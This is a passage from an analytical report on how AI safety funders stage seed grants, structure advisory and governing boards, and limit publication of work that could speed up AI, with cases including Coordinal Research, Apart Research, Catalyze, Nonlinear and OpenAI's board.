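GovAI's entrepreneurs-in-residence typically earn $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington, so they do not have to live on their $150,000 in seed money. A founder who lives on the seed grant has a personal reason to keep going. GovAI also treats a deliberate decision not to launch as a legitimate result and takes no stake in whatever they start. Both should make it easier for a founder to admit that an idea has failed.

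All three programs leave the second stage largely to other funders. In venture capital, by contrast, a firm that backs a company early can use what it learned from that investment to decide whether to invest more. An AI safety seed funder has to hope that another funder will look at the same results and reach the same conclusion.

### What studies of staged grants found

The best evidence on first and second grants comes from the US Department of Energy. Its Small Business Innovation Research program offered small firms up to $150,000 (in 2013) for about nine months of work to show that a technology could work. Winners could then apply for up to $1 million more. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) uses the department's confidential rankings of applicants to compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, a method called regression discontinuity design. Officials rank the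 firms in each competition without knowing how many awards there will be, and a separate office then sets the number. The last winner and the first loser should therefore be much alike, so a later gap between such firms is probably due to the grant.

The small grant had large effects. In the 2014 version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, it raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%, and of earning revenue from 52% to 63%. In Howell's 2019 report to the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, winners ended up with about 19% more employees than they would have had without the grant. The small grant also increased firms' patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, by about 250%, though this effect shrank by a fifth with each award a firm had won before.

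The $1 million grant did much less, despite being nearly seven times as large. It roughly doubled the same measure of patents and had no statistically significant effect on jobs, payroll, revenue or wages. Howell had too few second-stage applicants to compare those who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, so she compared all winners with all losers. That method usually overstates a grant's effect, because winners tend to be stronger firms already. The true effect may therefore be even smaller, although the small sample makes the estimate imprecise.

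Part of the explanation is who applied. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second grant. Firms that had already raised venture capital were especially likely not to apply. The rules required applicants to keep their original business strategy and excluded firms mostly owned by investors. As a result, many of the most promising firms had left the program before the second stage began.

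Howell also found that the officials' rankings did not predict how firms would do, which fits the poor record of expert judges elsewhere. Investors therefore had little reason to treat a grant as a mark of quality. She concludes that the money itself mattered, because firms used it to build and test prototypes that investors could then assess. Oscilla Power, a Seattle wave energy company, won its first grant in May 2011 to test its design and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November.

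A first grant can be too small to have this effect. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) studied a European Union program modeled on the American one. Grants of €500,000 to €2.5 million more than doubled a firm's chance of raising private equity, but €50,000 grants for feasibility tests made no difference to firms' performance. The paper attributes this to the small sums and to how far the work was from any market. The program later dropped the smaller grants. Firms that deserved a large grant but missed out because the budget had run out received a certificate of quality instead, and they did no better than other unsuccessful applicants.

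The American and European results on large grants seem to conflict. One possible reason is that European firms could apply for a large grant directly, so the best of them had not already left the applicant pool. The two studies suggest that a small first grant helps when it pays for something an outsider can inspect. A funder's endorsement probably does not help much if it comes with too little money.

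Howell recommended moving money from second grants to a larger number of first grants. AI safety funders should be slow to follow that advice. The firms she studied could seek second-stage funding from venture capitalists, and the small first grant did more to attract venture capital in cities that already had plenty of it. A safety nonprofit has no such investors, so its second-stage funding has to come from a donor.

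Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund that began inside the US aid agency USAID, is closer to philanthropy. It offered three tiers of funding for new ways to help poor people, with up to $100,000 for a pilot, up to $1 million for a rigorous test and up to $15 million for expansion. Its early portfolio of 43 awards to 41 innovations cost $16 million, including administration (Kremer 2023, *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*).

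Kremer and his colleagues could not put a value on every project, so they estimated a minimum return by comparing the benefits of only five with the cost of the whole portfolio. Where other funders had also paid to develop an innovation, they credited DIV only with its share. For example, DIV gave $430,000 to one of the five, a project to supply affordable reading glasses. A trial had found that glasses made tea pickers 22% more productive. The researchers assumed half of that gain and credited DIV with 5% of the benefit, or $31.8 million. The five projects produced $281 million of benefits through 2019, or at least $17 for every dollar in the portfolio. The same team had earlier estimated $5, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*.

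The method behind these numbers does not show what would have happened without DIV, since another funder might have supported the same innovations. Kremer discloses that he is DIV's scientific director and helped to develop some of the innovations. Even so, the margin is wide enough that the gains from the successes probably covered the cost of the failures several times over.

The tiers' contribution is harder to judge. Duflo and Kremer (2023) credit them with keeping investment decisions disciplined, but only two of the 41 innovations received both a pilot grant and a test grant within this portfolio. About 17% of pilots and 25% of tests went on to reach more than a million people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both reached roughly eight people per dollar. DIV's early record is therefore good evidence for making many small bets, but weak evidence that success in one stage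 predicts success in the next.

DIV also had better measurements than an AI safety funder can expect. It could count the people an innovation reached and measure its effect in randomized trials. Someone deciding on a follow-on grant in AI safety usually relies on papers, early users and the opinions of colleagues, so the test in the ten-project example may be right much less than 80% of the time.

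### What happened to Coordinal Research

The way Coordinal Research used its seed money left the main question open for most of a year. Its founder, Ronak Mehta, wanted to build a platform where a safety researcher could describe an experiment and have AI agents write the code, run it and report the results. He published an unusually frank postmortem in May 2026.

Mehta left a machine learning job in late 2024 and joined Catalyze's pilot. He and his first co-founder there split up in January 2025, and he then teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau. They spent much of the next few months on grant applications that all failed, while Mehta paid for computing out of his savings. In April, a funder who had turned down both men's pitches at Catalyze decided to fund them after all. The money came through Manifund, a website where donors support such projects. Mehta's page there lists gifts of $85,000,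 $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000, plus a few small ones, for a total of about $125,000.

Coordinal had planned to be a nonprofit, but the founders went back and forth about its legal form until Mehta tired of the question and registered a Delaware company in a day. He was frustrated by how long nonprofit funders took to answer, and both founders suspected that only a company could raise money fast enough to grow. The donations became an investment that could later convert into shares, with any proceeds to go back to the donors' Manifund accounts. That autumn the founders joined an accelerator and learned that investors mostly wanted security software, and that to raise substantial funding they would have had to give up much of their safety goal.

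Mehta and Thibodeau parted in October 2025. Mehta began working with another co-founder in November, but they parted in late January 2026. He then made a final attempt on his own, spending about $30,000 on computing to run his system on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from the testing organization METR. He nearly tripled the system's average score in a month. But a friend who tried the public version of the platform could not work out how to use it.

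Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving had asked what it would cost to build an organization that replicates research automatically. Mehta sent a one-year budget of $1 million, which covered three engineers or researchers and included $250,000 for computing. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving declined, citing too little research experience. Mehta was already exhausted and put the company into hibernation.

He concludes that "small grants below the threshold of the work may be net-negative", because they keep founders trying without letting them do what they set out to do. More than half of his $125,000 would go to computing and contractors, and the rest could not pay two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. He thinks founders need six to twelve months without having to think about fundraising, and he found six-month grant cycles with no contact in between especially hard.

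The coin-toss row in the table and Europe's €50,000 grants lend Mehta's claim some support, but his own experience supports it only in part. The experiment that produced his best evidence took a month and cost $30,000, so the seed money was ample for testing the technology. It was too little for building a platform, paying two founders and looking for the next grant all at once. Mehta acknowledges this, and wishes he had run the experiment six to ten months earlier and ignored the platform. A seed funder could have helped by agreeing with him at the start on the one result that would matter most.

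It is less clear that an earlier result would have won him the second grant. If his research experience was the obstacle, better software would not have removed it, and he could have learned this for free in 2025. The delay also hurt him because, by the time he wrote the postmortem, newer AI models matched or beat his scores without his system. In a field that moves this fast, a result from the seed stage loses its value within months, so slow decisions about follow-on grants waste what the first grant paid for.

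Staging worked for the donors, who lost about $125,000 on an idea that might otherwise have consumed $1 million. Mehta lost more, because he did three jobs unpaid that he reckons would have cost close to $1 million a year at industry rates. The ten-project example leaves out unpaid work. If each seed stage also used about $250,000 worth of unpaid work that people could have done elsewhere, the $2.5 million gain would disappear. A small first grant limits the donor's loss partly by moving some of it to the founders. GovAI avoids this by paying a separate salary, but that raises the cost of each attempt to at least $230,000 for a founder in Washington.

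### When the second grant does not come

Apart Research, which runs short research competitions and helps newcomers become AI safety researchers, had already shown results with smaller grants, but in 2025 it ran short of money and had to appeal to the public at short notice. Apart said it had been confident of a new grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had exceeded expectations on its previous one. By its account, the person handling its application rated it second among the grants under review, but the fund had too little money for a request of that size.

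Apart admits that it planned its growth assuming its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024. It also had trouble getting timely answers, and it received less support from Coefficient Giving than it had hoped. Donors were willing to pay for specific research projects, but few would support the organization as a whole. Its advice to others includes relying less on past results when predicting what grantmakers will do. This is Apart's version, written during a fundraising campaign, and the larger funder may have had doubts about its work. But if the account of the Long-Term Future Fund's decision is right, Apart passed the test and still did not get the money.

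Venture capitalists call this "financing risk", the danger that a sound project can't raise money for its next stage. It can cancel the benefit of starting small. In the ten-project example, 3.2 projects pass the test, and each is worth on average $1.1 million more than the $900,000 it still needs. If only half of them find a funder and the rest produce nothing, the gain falls from $2.5 million to about $760,000. If fewer than about 28% find one, the seed grants lose money overall, even if the donor chose well.

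Larger and less frequent grants reduce this risk and would give founders the uninterrupted time that Mehta wanted, but they also make it more expensive to stop, as Kerr and colleagues point out. A cheaper remedy would be for seed funders to ask the likely second-stage funders beforehand what result would persuade them and how much money they expect to have. Mehta might then have learned which experiment to run first, or that his experience would count against him, though asking would not have helped Apart if the fund's finances worsened later.

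### Harm that a small grant cannot contain

A team with a small budget can still do serious harm. For example, a team that receives $50,000 to study how models learn might discover a cheaper way to train them and post the method online in its third month. The donor could refuse a second grant, but nobody could take the method back. If one of the ten projects did $3 million of harm in this way, the $2.5 million gain would become a loss of about $500,000.

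Small grants can make such accidents more likely, because the same money starts more teams. With $1 million, a donor can fund one project in full or seed ten. If each team has a 2% chance of making a serious, irreversible mistake in its first year, the chance of at least one is 2% with one project and about 18% with ten. Donors who give many small grants therefore have more reason to look for downside risk before the first payment, even though each grant seems too small to justify much checking.

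Other harms appear only once an organization grows. Staging could limit these, depending on what the funder looks for. Suppose a project would do $5 million of harm at full size. If the funder's test recognizes the danger 80% of the time, the expected harm is $1 million. But follow-on funders usually look for progress, and a tool that speeds up AI development may show excellent progress. If good projects pass 80% of the time and the harmful one passes just as often, the expected harm is $4 million. Reviewers should therefore assess harm again at the second stage, when they can examine months of actual work, which is far better evidence of the danger than the original plan.

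A second review also covers only organizations that still want the donor's money. A safety start-up with investors can skip it, as many of the venture-backed firms in Howell's study did.

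## What can an advisory board do, and when does it need real power?

Founders make most of their decisions between grants, when no funder is reviewing their work. An advisory board can catch some of their mistakes during that time if they ask for advice and are willing to take it. It can't stop founders who ignore its advice, and it may never learn what they are doing if they don't ask. A governing board has the legal power to stop them, but when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, it had to take him back within days.

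### What each kind of overseer can see and stop

The lightest form of oversight is a mentor whom founders call when they want help. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program*, a call for applicants, offered founders this kind of access to outside experts and experienced entrepreneurs. Founders may tell a mentor about problems they would hide from a donor, because a mentor can't take anything away from them. An advisory board is a more formal version with named members. If founders ignore the members, they can resign, which embarrasses an organization that used their names to win trust.

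A funder can also send an observer, who reads the board's papers and attends its meetings but has no vote. Microsoft had one at OpenAI from late 2023 until July 2024. Founders listen to an observer mainly because the funder decides whether to fund them again.

A fiscal sponsor has more power because it controls the bank account. The charity incubator AIM, still registered as Charity Entrepreneurship, often pays seed grants for its new charities into accounts at the Players Philanthropy Fund, an American sponsor that keeps a separate account for each project. A sponsor can refuse a payment that would break the law or fall outside the project's charitable purpose, but it would rarely know enough about AI to object to a dangerous experiment.

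The table shows the usual powers, which a contract can change.

| Overseer | What it sees | What it can block | What it can do if founders refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal mentor | Whatever founders bring up | Nothing | Stop helping |
| Advisory board | What founders send it | Nothing, unless founders have agreed to a veto | Resign, in public if necessary |
| Funder's observer | Board papers and most meetings | Nothing directly | Advise the funder not to pay again |
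| Fiscal sponsor | Payments, contracts and accounts | Spending outside the law or the agreed purpose | Withhold the money or end the sponsorship |
| Governing board | Anything it asks for | Any major decision | Replace the head or close the organization |

In practice, a governing board often uses very little of this power. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, Holden Karnofsky describes a board as the people who formally control a nonprofit. He draws on his experience with several boards and with many more that he dealt with as a funder. *How to Structure a Non-Profit Board*, a collection of advice, reports that Karnofsky sees the board's main job as the narrow one of acting as a check, while others want it to help set the organization's vision and strategy.

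A board that can overrule the head of its organization may still act like an advisory board. In *Who Sets My Org's Agenda*, the head of a small organization called ALTER describes a meeting where this happened. The board members were attentive and friendly and commented on the plans in front of them, but they didn't set a direction, weigh the risk of mission drift, or tell the head that anything was a mistake.

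One reason is that the head of an organization often chooses who sits on its board. A commenter on *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* noted that donors have no say in these appointments. The commenter also doubted that the board is the only check on a chief executive, because large funders of small organizations have enormous power and often investigate thoroughly. This seems right for an organization that depends on two or three grants, at least when a grant is up for renewal.

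### Catalyze and the advisers it lacked

Catalyze's 2023 plan included both kinds of board. Two outsiders sat on the board of its foundation and shared in important decisions. They were Stan van Wingerden, who ran operations and finance at Timaeus, a new AI safety research group, and Magdalena Wache, an independent safety researcher who had been through MATS. The advisory board had two members at the time, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Jan-Willem van Putten, a co-founder of the charity Training for Good.

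Kidd based his grant to Catalyze on a figure of $15,000, enough for three months of running costs. In explaining the grant, he noted that nobody on the core team had much experience of AI safety grantmaking or of comparing one cause with another. He and van Putten knew how to select applicants, but he wanted Catalyze to add an adviser who had made grants in the field, as well as the expert on dual-use research. The dual-use expert would have had plenty to assess at the company in Catalyze's first cohort that planned to keep some of its tools private.

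It is unclear whether Catalyze appointed either adviser. Kidd's website still listed him as an adviser in early 2026. By then Catalyze had incubated about 15 organizations, and its program page listed visiting experts but no advisory board, according to the March 2026 version reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. Founders could attend private question sessions with Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, Chris Akin of Apollo Research and Eric Ho of Goodfire. These experts know a great deal about building organizations in this field, but answering founders' questions doesn't give them a duty to warn Catalyze that one of its projects is dangerous. Sevilla and Ho also come from organizations already involved in the dispute over dual-use work. That experience could make them better advisers on the subject, but critics of those organizations would be unlikely to accept their approval as independent.

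Catalyze's staff also kept the decision about whom to admit. Its job advertisements from autumn 2025 sought a second and third employee who would interview applicants and make the final choices with the rest of the team. One of them would also be responsible for finding enough strong founders. Regrantors in Catalyze's funding network bring some grantmaking experience, but they get involved after the incubator has already helped to build the organization.

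Kidd published his conflicts of interest alongside the grant. He was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, and one of its three core staff had been a MATS participant. He expected many of the founders it would support to come from MATS too, and funders might judge MATS by what its alumni achieve. Catalyze also hoped to rent space at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office he had co-founded and whose board he sat on. He drew no income from Catalyze or the office.

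None of this suggests that Kidd gave bad advice, and he named Catalyze's weaknesses publicly. But all his interests favored having more organizations, so it is awkward to rely on him to say that a particular one should not exist. As a donor, he also had leverage that most advisers lack, but he recommended the two appointments without making them a condition of his funding. A donor in the same position could pay for the first month and release the rest once the new adviser has agreed to serve.

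### What the Nonlinear Fund's advisers were for

In 2021 a new organization, the Nonlinear Fund, announced that it would research which AI safety projects would be most useful and then pay people to do them. One donor was covering all its costs. The fund acknowledged that projects in this area can easily make things worse, and said a panel of advisers would vet its work to spot dangers beforehand. It named five advisers, including Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, and Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician and entrepreneur.

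One reader of the announcement welcomed the panel and asked Nonlinear to say more about the harm it might do, particularly to the reputation of others in the field. Another pointed out that neither founder had a background in technical safety research. Kat Woods, one of the founders, replied that she lost sleep over the possibility of doing harm. She said she had dropped a project the year before because some experts were worried about it, although their arguments had not convinced her, and that she intended to take the same approach at Nonlinear. She was also looking for machine learning experts to form a technical advisory board.

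Her example shows that advice can stop a project even when the founder disagrees with it, but also how much depends on the founder. Woods added that no project will please everyone, so she would still have to decide which objections counted. She did not specify in her reply how often the advisers would meet, what documents they would see or how many objections would be enough to stop a project. A founder with less humility could have published the same list of names, and a donor could not have told the difference from the list.

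Nonlinear later dropped "Fund" from its name and shifted its focus back and forth between AI safety and existential risk more generally. It also launched projects of its own, including a podcast of essays read aloud. Those may have been good choices, but a panel appointed to vet individual projects has no obvious occasion to ask whether the organization is still doing what it set out to do.

In September 2023 Ben Pace, who had helped run a shared office for the field, published complaints from two former employees of Nonlinear about low and unclear pay, isolation and fear of retaliation. Nonlinear called the accusations false or misleading. It said that the two, out of 21 employees, had received most of their pay as travel and living costs, and it cited a written work contract and recordings of job interviews. Whichever account is more accurate, advisers who vet project ideas have no reason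 to inspect contracts, pay or working conditions. A governing board could have asked for the contract and spoken to both employees while they still worked there. An essay on boards republished by The Nonlinear Library, Nonlinear's podcast, recommends this kind of contact with junior staff, because they see a different side of an organization than its managers do.

### What $30 million bought at OpenAI

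The most ambitious attempt by an AI safety funder to oversee a grantee began in 2017. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy (2017) responded by proposing to give $10 million a year for three years and have Karnofsky, its executive director at the time, join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would jointly oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It thought that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might become extraordinarily important and influence events far more than groups that work only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, much more often than most directors do. He would argue for research on alignment, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research, but as one of several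 directors he would have to persuade the others.

Open Philanthropy also planned to review the partnership informally each year and more deeply after three years. One of its questions was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". That is a good test, but outsiders can't apply it. Someone on the funder's side, who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, later wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The same person was unsure what the law allowed anyone to share, and said that one director's influence is always hard to establish.

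Critics thought the seat cost too much. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that OpenAI gained an endorsement as a safety project as well as the money. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Others later asked whether the money had sped up AI. The person on the funder's side thought OpenAI would otherwise have raised its next round sooner, and hoped that taking part had slowed things down. Karnofsky has said that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. Nobody can settle whether the grant sped up AI without knowing what OpenAI would have done with less money. Hoffman's point about endorsement is easier to accept, and it also applies to advisory boards, because an organization benefits from the names on its board even if those people never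 change a decision.

Open Philanthropy's financial leverage over OpenAI was weak from the start and soon shrank. OpenAI had other large sources of money, so the threat not to renew the grant carried little weight. Those other sources were also part of why Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the grant's size. Microsoft's first $1 billion, in 2019, was a hundred times the grant's annual amount. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario helped to found Anthropic. When the grant began, he was engaged to Daniela and shared a house with Dario and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who were also Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships at the time. They probably made the partnership possible, but they also made it harder for the funder to judge OpenAI independently.

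### The dismissal that did not last

OpenAI's nonprofit board formally controlled the whole organization, including the company that investors had funded. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him there. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

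A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. But the directors had no way to keep the staff and computing power that made OpenAI worth governing. They also gave employees very little explanation, which made it harder for anyone to take their side.

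The board also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, the board could hardly have judged beforehand whether to release the organization's most important product.

Employees of a small safety nonprofit don't have a standing offer from Microsoft, as OpenAI's did, and its donors would probably want to hear the board's reasons for removing a leader. But as the commenter on *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* described, if an organization is one person's mission, it may struggle on without that person and then close, so directors hesitate to use the one power they clearly have. Removal may also be too drastic for most of the problems that the board of a five-person nonprofit meets. Smaller powers, such as the right to delay a single decision, would be more useful both to that board and to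 OpenAI's, which was too weak for the company it governed.

### Who is independent in a small field?

Catalyze and OpenAI both had overseers with close ties to the people they oversaw. It is hard to see how either could have avoided this, because the people who understand the work have usually trained, funded or employed one another. Kidd, for example, advises five organizations including Catalyze, sits on the board of the London office, gives away money through Manifund and co-leads MATS, which has supported 446 researchers.

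AIM sees such ties as an advantage. Its trustees, who have the legal powers of a governing board, include founders of charities that it incubated, one of its own co-founders and a former senior staff member. AIM says these people have run effective charities and know enough about AIM to advise on strategy. It also says that their closeness to the people it serves should keep it true to its mission, and that they can hold senior managers to account in a way that other employees could not.

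The first reason is sound. The others are only partly convincing, because a founder who becomes a trustee is someone for whom the program worked. People who left without a co-founder, or whose charity failed, might have more to say about its faults. Two of the five trustees in March 2025 had been senior managers until the previous July, so they may have to judge decisions they helped to make. The trustees are the charity's only legal members, and they choose new trustees themselves. AIM took some care over the change of roles. The board revoked Karolina Sarek's authority to sign documents for the charity on the day she became a trustee. The board also plans to add people with legal, financial and other professional expertise.

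Such closeness would probably distort judgment more at an AI safety incubator, because its trustees could not check a favorable impression against data on lives or incomes.

The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is to recruit board members from outside the field. An academic who commented on *Open Board Recruitment Should Be a Norm* argued that such members would reduce the appearance of conflicts and bring experience from ordinary nonprofits. They would be good at noticing missing contracts or a founder who sets their own salary, but much worse at judging whether a paper on training methods is dangerous. A board therefore also needs members with ties to the field, who should leave the room when their own interests come up.

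### Do outside directors improve results?

Most of the research concerns companies. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied American rules that forced some listed companies to add outside directors. Because the rules forced the change, they could separate the directors' effect from the tendency of certain companies to choose outside directors. They found that performance improved where it was easy for outsiders to learn about the business and got worse where it was hard. A young AI safety organization is closer to the second case, because its work is technical and few outsiders follow it.

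Closer contact with investors seems to help start-ups. Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend found that when a new direct flight shortened the trip between venture capitalists and companies they had already funded, those companies produced more patents and were more likely to reach the stock market. The investors had votes and money as well as advice, so the result is weak evidence about advisers who can only advise. Like the studies of expert reviewers, this study did not measure harm to the public.

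### When advice is enough

A board prevents a harmful decision only if it hears of the plan in time, recognizes the danger and gets the founders to stop. A made-up example shows which of these is worth improving. The board learns of half of all harmful plans in time and recognizes the danger in 80% of those. Better information raises the first figure to 90%, and a veto forces the founders to obey every warning. The table gives the share of harmful plans that the board stops.

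| Founders | Advice only | Better information | A veto | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heed 90% of warnings | 36% | 65% | 40% | 72% |
| Heed 20% of warnings | 8% | 14% | 40% | 72% |

A veto adds almost nothing when founders listen to the board, while better information nearly doubles what the board achieves. The veto matters far more once founders have stopped listening. But it can backfire if it leads founders who do listen to hide things from the board. If the board then hears about only 30% of harmful plans, it stops 24% of all harmful plans, fewer than it did with advice alone.

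Founders who have stopped listening also have little reason to accept a veto, so it makes sense to agree on one at the start, as Apollo Research tried to do with its reserved board seat. Limiting the veto to a few decisions, such as changes of legal form and the release of results that an adviser has flagged as dual-use, would let founders keep talking freely about the rest. If the grant agreement requires the advisory board's consent for these decisions, the board can have a veto without becoming a governing board.

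The board then needs regular information. Founders could send it a short report every three months on new research plans, forthcoming publications and changes in funding, and members could talk to junior staff without the founders present. The board also needs fixed meeting dates, because founders are most likely to postpone meetings when they are in trouble.

Somebody also has to notice if the board stops working. *Bad Actors Are Not the Main Issue in EA Governance* points out that boards are accountable only to themselves, and urges them to review their own performance. Self-review takes little effort, but a board that has stopped paying attention will probably skip it. An advisory board could instead report to the seed funder. If it reported only missed meetings and warnings that founders overrode, founders could still admit ordinary problems to it without fearing for their next grant.

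This is a lot to ask of volunteers. An adviser who spent two hours per quarter on each of the eleven organizations in Catalyze's pilot would work 88 hours a year. Someone with five advisory roles and a full-time job is unlikely to do that much unpaid work. Funders who want advisers to do more than lend their names will probably have to pay them, and should pay them directly so that their income doesn't depend on the founders.

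## Can a funder stop a grantee from publishing work that speeds up AI?

A funder can delay or limit publication if the grantee agrees to this in the grant contract. It can't take back a result that is already online, or stop people from taking what they know with them when they leave. Few AI safety funders use this limited power. The public calls and terms of the UK's Alignment Project, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and Coefficient Giving contain no general rule on publishing capabilities-relevant work.

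Safety research sometimes helps people build stronger models. In 2023 Michael Poli and colleagues found a way for language models to handle longer texts, and wrote that it "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research. Guest and colleagues cite this case but suspect, much as Kidd does, that such accidental help matters little overall. A reviewer would also find such papers hard to identify in advance. The interpretability researchers were trying to understand existing models, and few people would have seen a reason to hold their papers back.

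### Six ways to limit what gets out

The first option is to fund only projects that should help safety more than capabilities. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation ruled out proposals for its program on safe AI systems if they would improve safety mainly by raising scores on ordinary performance tests. One reader noticed that this still allowed tools and insights that might help capabilities researchers more than safety researchers. Guest and colleagues suggest that applicants explain in detail why their project reduces risk, and that critics then look for flaws in the explanation. Either way, the funder decides before the work starts, so it can't account for unexpected discoveries.

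A written publication policy sets out which results an organization's staff should keep internal and who may release them. A funder who relies on such a policy trusts the organization's leaders to apply it.

In a pre-publication review, someone outside the research team has a fixed time to read a draft and object. Companies that pay for university research often get 30 to 60 days to check papers for trade secrets and patentable inventions, and a safety funder could use the same period to look for results that would speed up AI. But universities usually refuse to let a sponsor veto publication. American export rules exempt basic research that researchers are free to publish, and a university that accepts a veto can lose the exemption, which makes it harder to employ foreign researchers on the project.

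With restricted sharing, only vetted people get the code or the finding. Guest and colleagues suggest giving dual-use findings only to people who work on safeguards for powerful AI. They name two bodies that have shown interest in passing such findings along: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These four companies have the most use for a new safeguard and are also the best placed to turn a dual-use finding into a stronger model.

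A charter or legal form is the only one of the six that can bind an organization after its founders leave, but donors can rarely enforce it. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, for example, generally only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose.

Finally, a clause in the grant agreement can make a breach expensive. Suppose a founder with a $150,000 grant has a result that would help raise $5 million from investors. If the funder has an even chance of noticing the breach and recovering the whole grant, the founder expects to lose $75,000. That won't deter anyone who is confident of getting the investment. A nonprofit that has spent its grant on salaries may be unable to repay it, but losing the next grant is a serious threat if it has no other income.

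| Tool | Who judges | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing projects | The funder, before it pays | Nothing, because the grantee has promised nothing about publication |
| Publication policy | The organization's own leaders | They discipline or dismiss the person responsible |
| Review before release | A reviewer named in the agreement | Whatever penalty the agreement sets |
| Restricted sharing | Whoever controls the list of vetted users | The user loses access and may face a lawsuit |
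| Charter or legal form | Directors, then shareholders, state officials or courts | A lawsuit, or new directors |
| Grant clause | The funder | The funder stops paying, reclaims money or refuses another grant |

### What current grant terms require

The Alignment Project, a coalition led by AISI, had £27 million for alignment research when it announced its first 60 grantees, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that any restrictions "will be determined on a case-by-case basis", depending on the source of the money and the type of project. It added that venture-backed companies might face further limits on commercial or sensitive information.

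Some of the grants come from DSIT, the government department that AISI is part of. Its standard contract has no clause on capabilities and doesn't require review before release. It lists "publishing and publicising the results of research" among the costs that a research grant can cover. The grantee owns the results, and the department gets a license to use and publish them. A confidentiality clause protects the department's information, which might include something its staff contributed but probably not the grantee's findings.

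The same contract gives the department a lot of power over the money. The department reviews each grant every month, pays only after the grantee has spent the money, and can change the funded work by giving notice. If it decides a grantee has broken an important term, it can suspend, cut or end the grant, or demand some or all of the money back. But publishing a better way to train models breaks none of the standard terms, unless the department decides one of the grantee's staff has brought the department into disrepute. The contract also ends with the funding period. AISI recommends four to six months for the projects it funds directly, and papers often come out later than that. The department could write a publication rule into a particular project's description, and its "case-by-case" answer suggests it sometimes might.

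AISI also runs a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000. According to AISI's *Grants*, recipients must report on their progress and meet the institute regularly. This would at least give its staff a chance to hear about a worrying result before the public does.

Schmidt Sciences offers between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars per project for research on understanding and controlling advanced AI. Its 2026 call sets no condition on publishing the results. *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) explains that Schmidt Sciences prefers to make gifts through "a simple letter", because grants need signed agreements with terms on matters such as intellectual property. Gifts save universities paperwork but give the funder few terms to enforce.

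The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum now manages, gave 11 grantees a total of more than $5 million in 2025. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions no conditions on publishing, although the grantees' contracts may contain some. Several of the projects test whether AI could help with biological or cyber attacks, so publishing the results carelessly could help attackers as well as AI developers.

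Coefficient Giving has relied on choosing the right projects to fund. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025), issued under its former name, Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. The request included no condition on publication or capabilities. Applicants who wanted to start a new organization faced a higher bar and more checks, but the request did not connect these with the risk of speeding up AI.

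Coefficient Giving's later *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning did consider that risk. It acknowledged that such projects might produce useful training data or encourage developers to chase higher test scores. The funder thought the benefits would probably outweigh this, since it planned to spend only $8–10 million and wanted tools for particular tasks rather than better underlying models. It also tried to limit the scope to avoid encouraging AI systems that act on their own or deceive people. Yet one project it invited would generate forecasting questions automatically, partly to train AI forecasters, which is close to the danger it had described. Its staff would have had to judge such proposals one by one. The call closed in February 2026, when Coefficient Giving was winding down its forecasting fund.

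The one firm publication rule among these funders requires openness. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is helping to pay for a 2026 call on the safety of interacting AI systems. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*, anyone who takes Google.org's money must release their code under an open license within three months of writing it. A team with dangerous code can turn down that money and still apply to the call's other funders. The call, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, also forbids lobbying, and Schmidt Sciences caps overhead costs at 10% on the projects it pays for. Funders are willing to set conditions, so leaving out one on work that speeds up AI is a choice. They may fear putting off academics, or agree with Coefficient Giving that grants of this size can't speed up AI by much.

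### What Catalyze relied on

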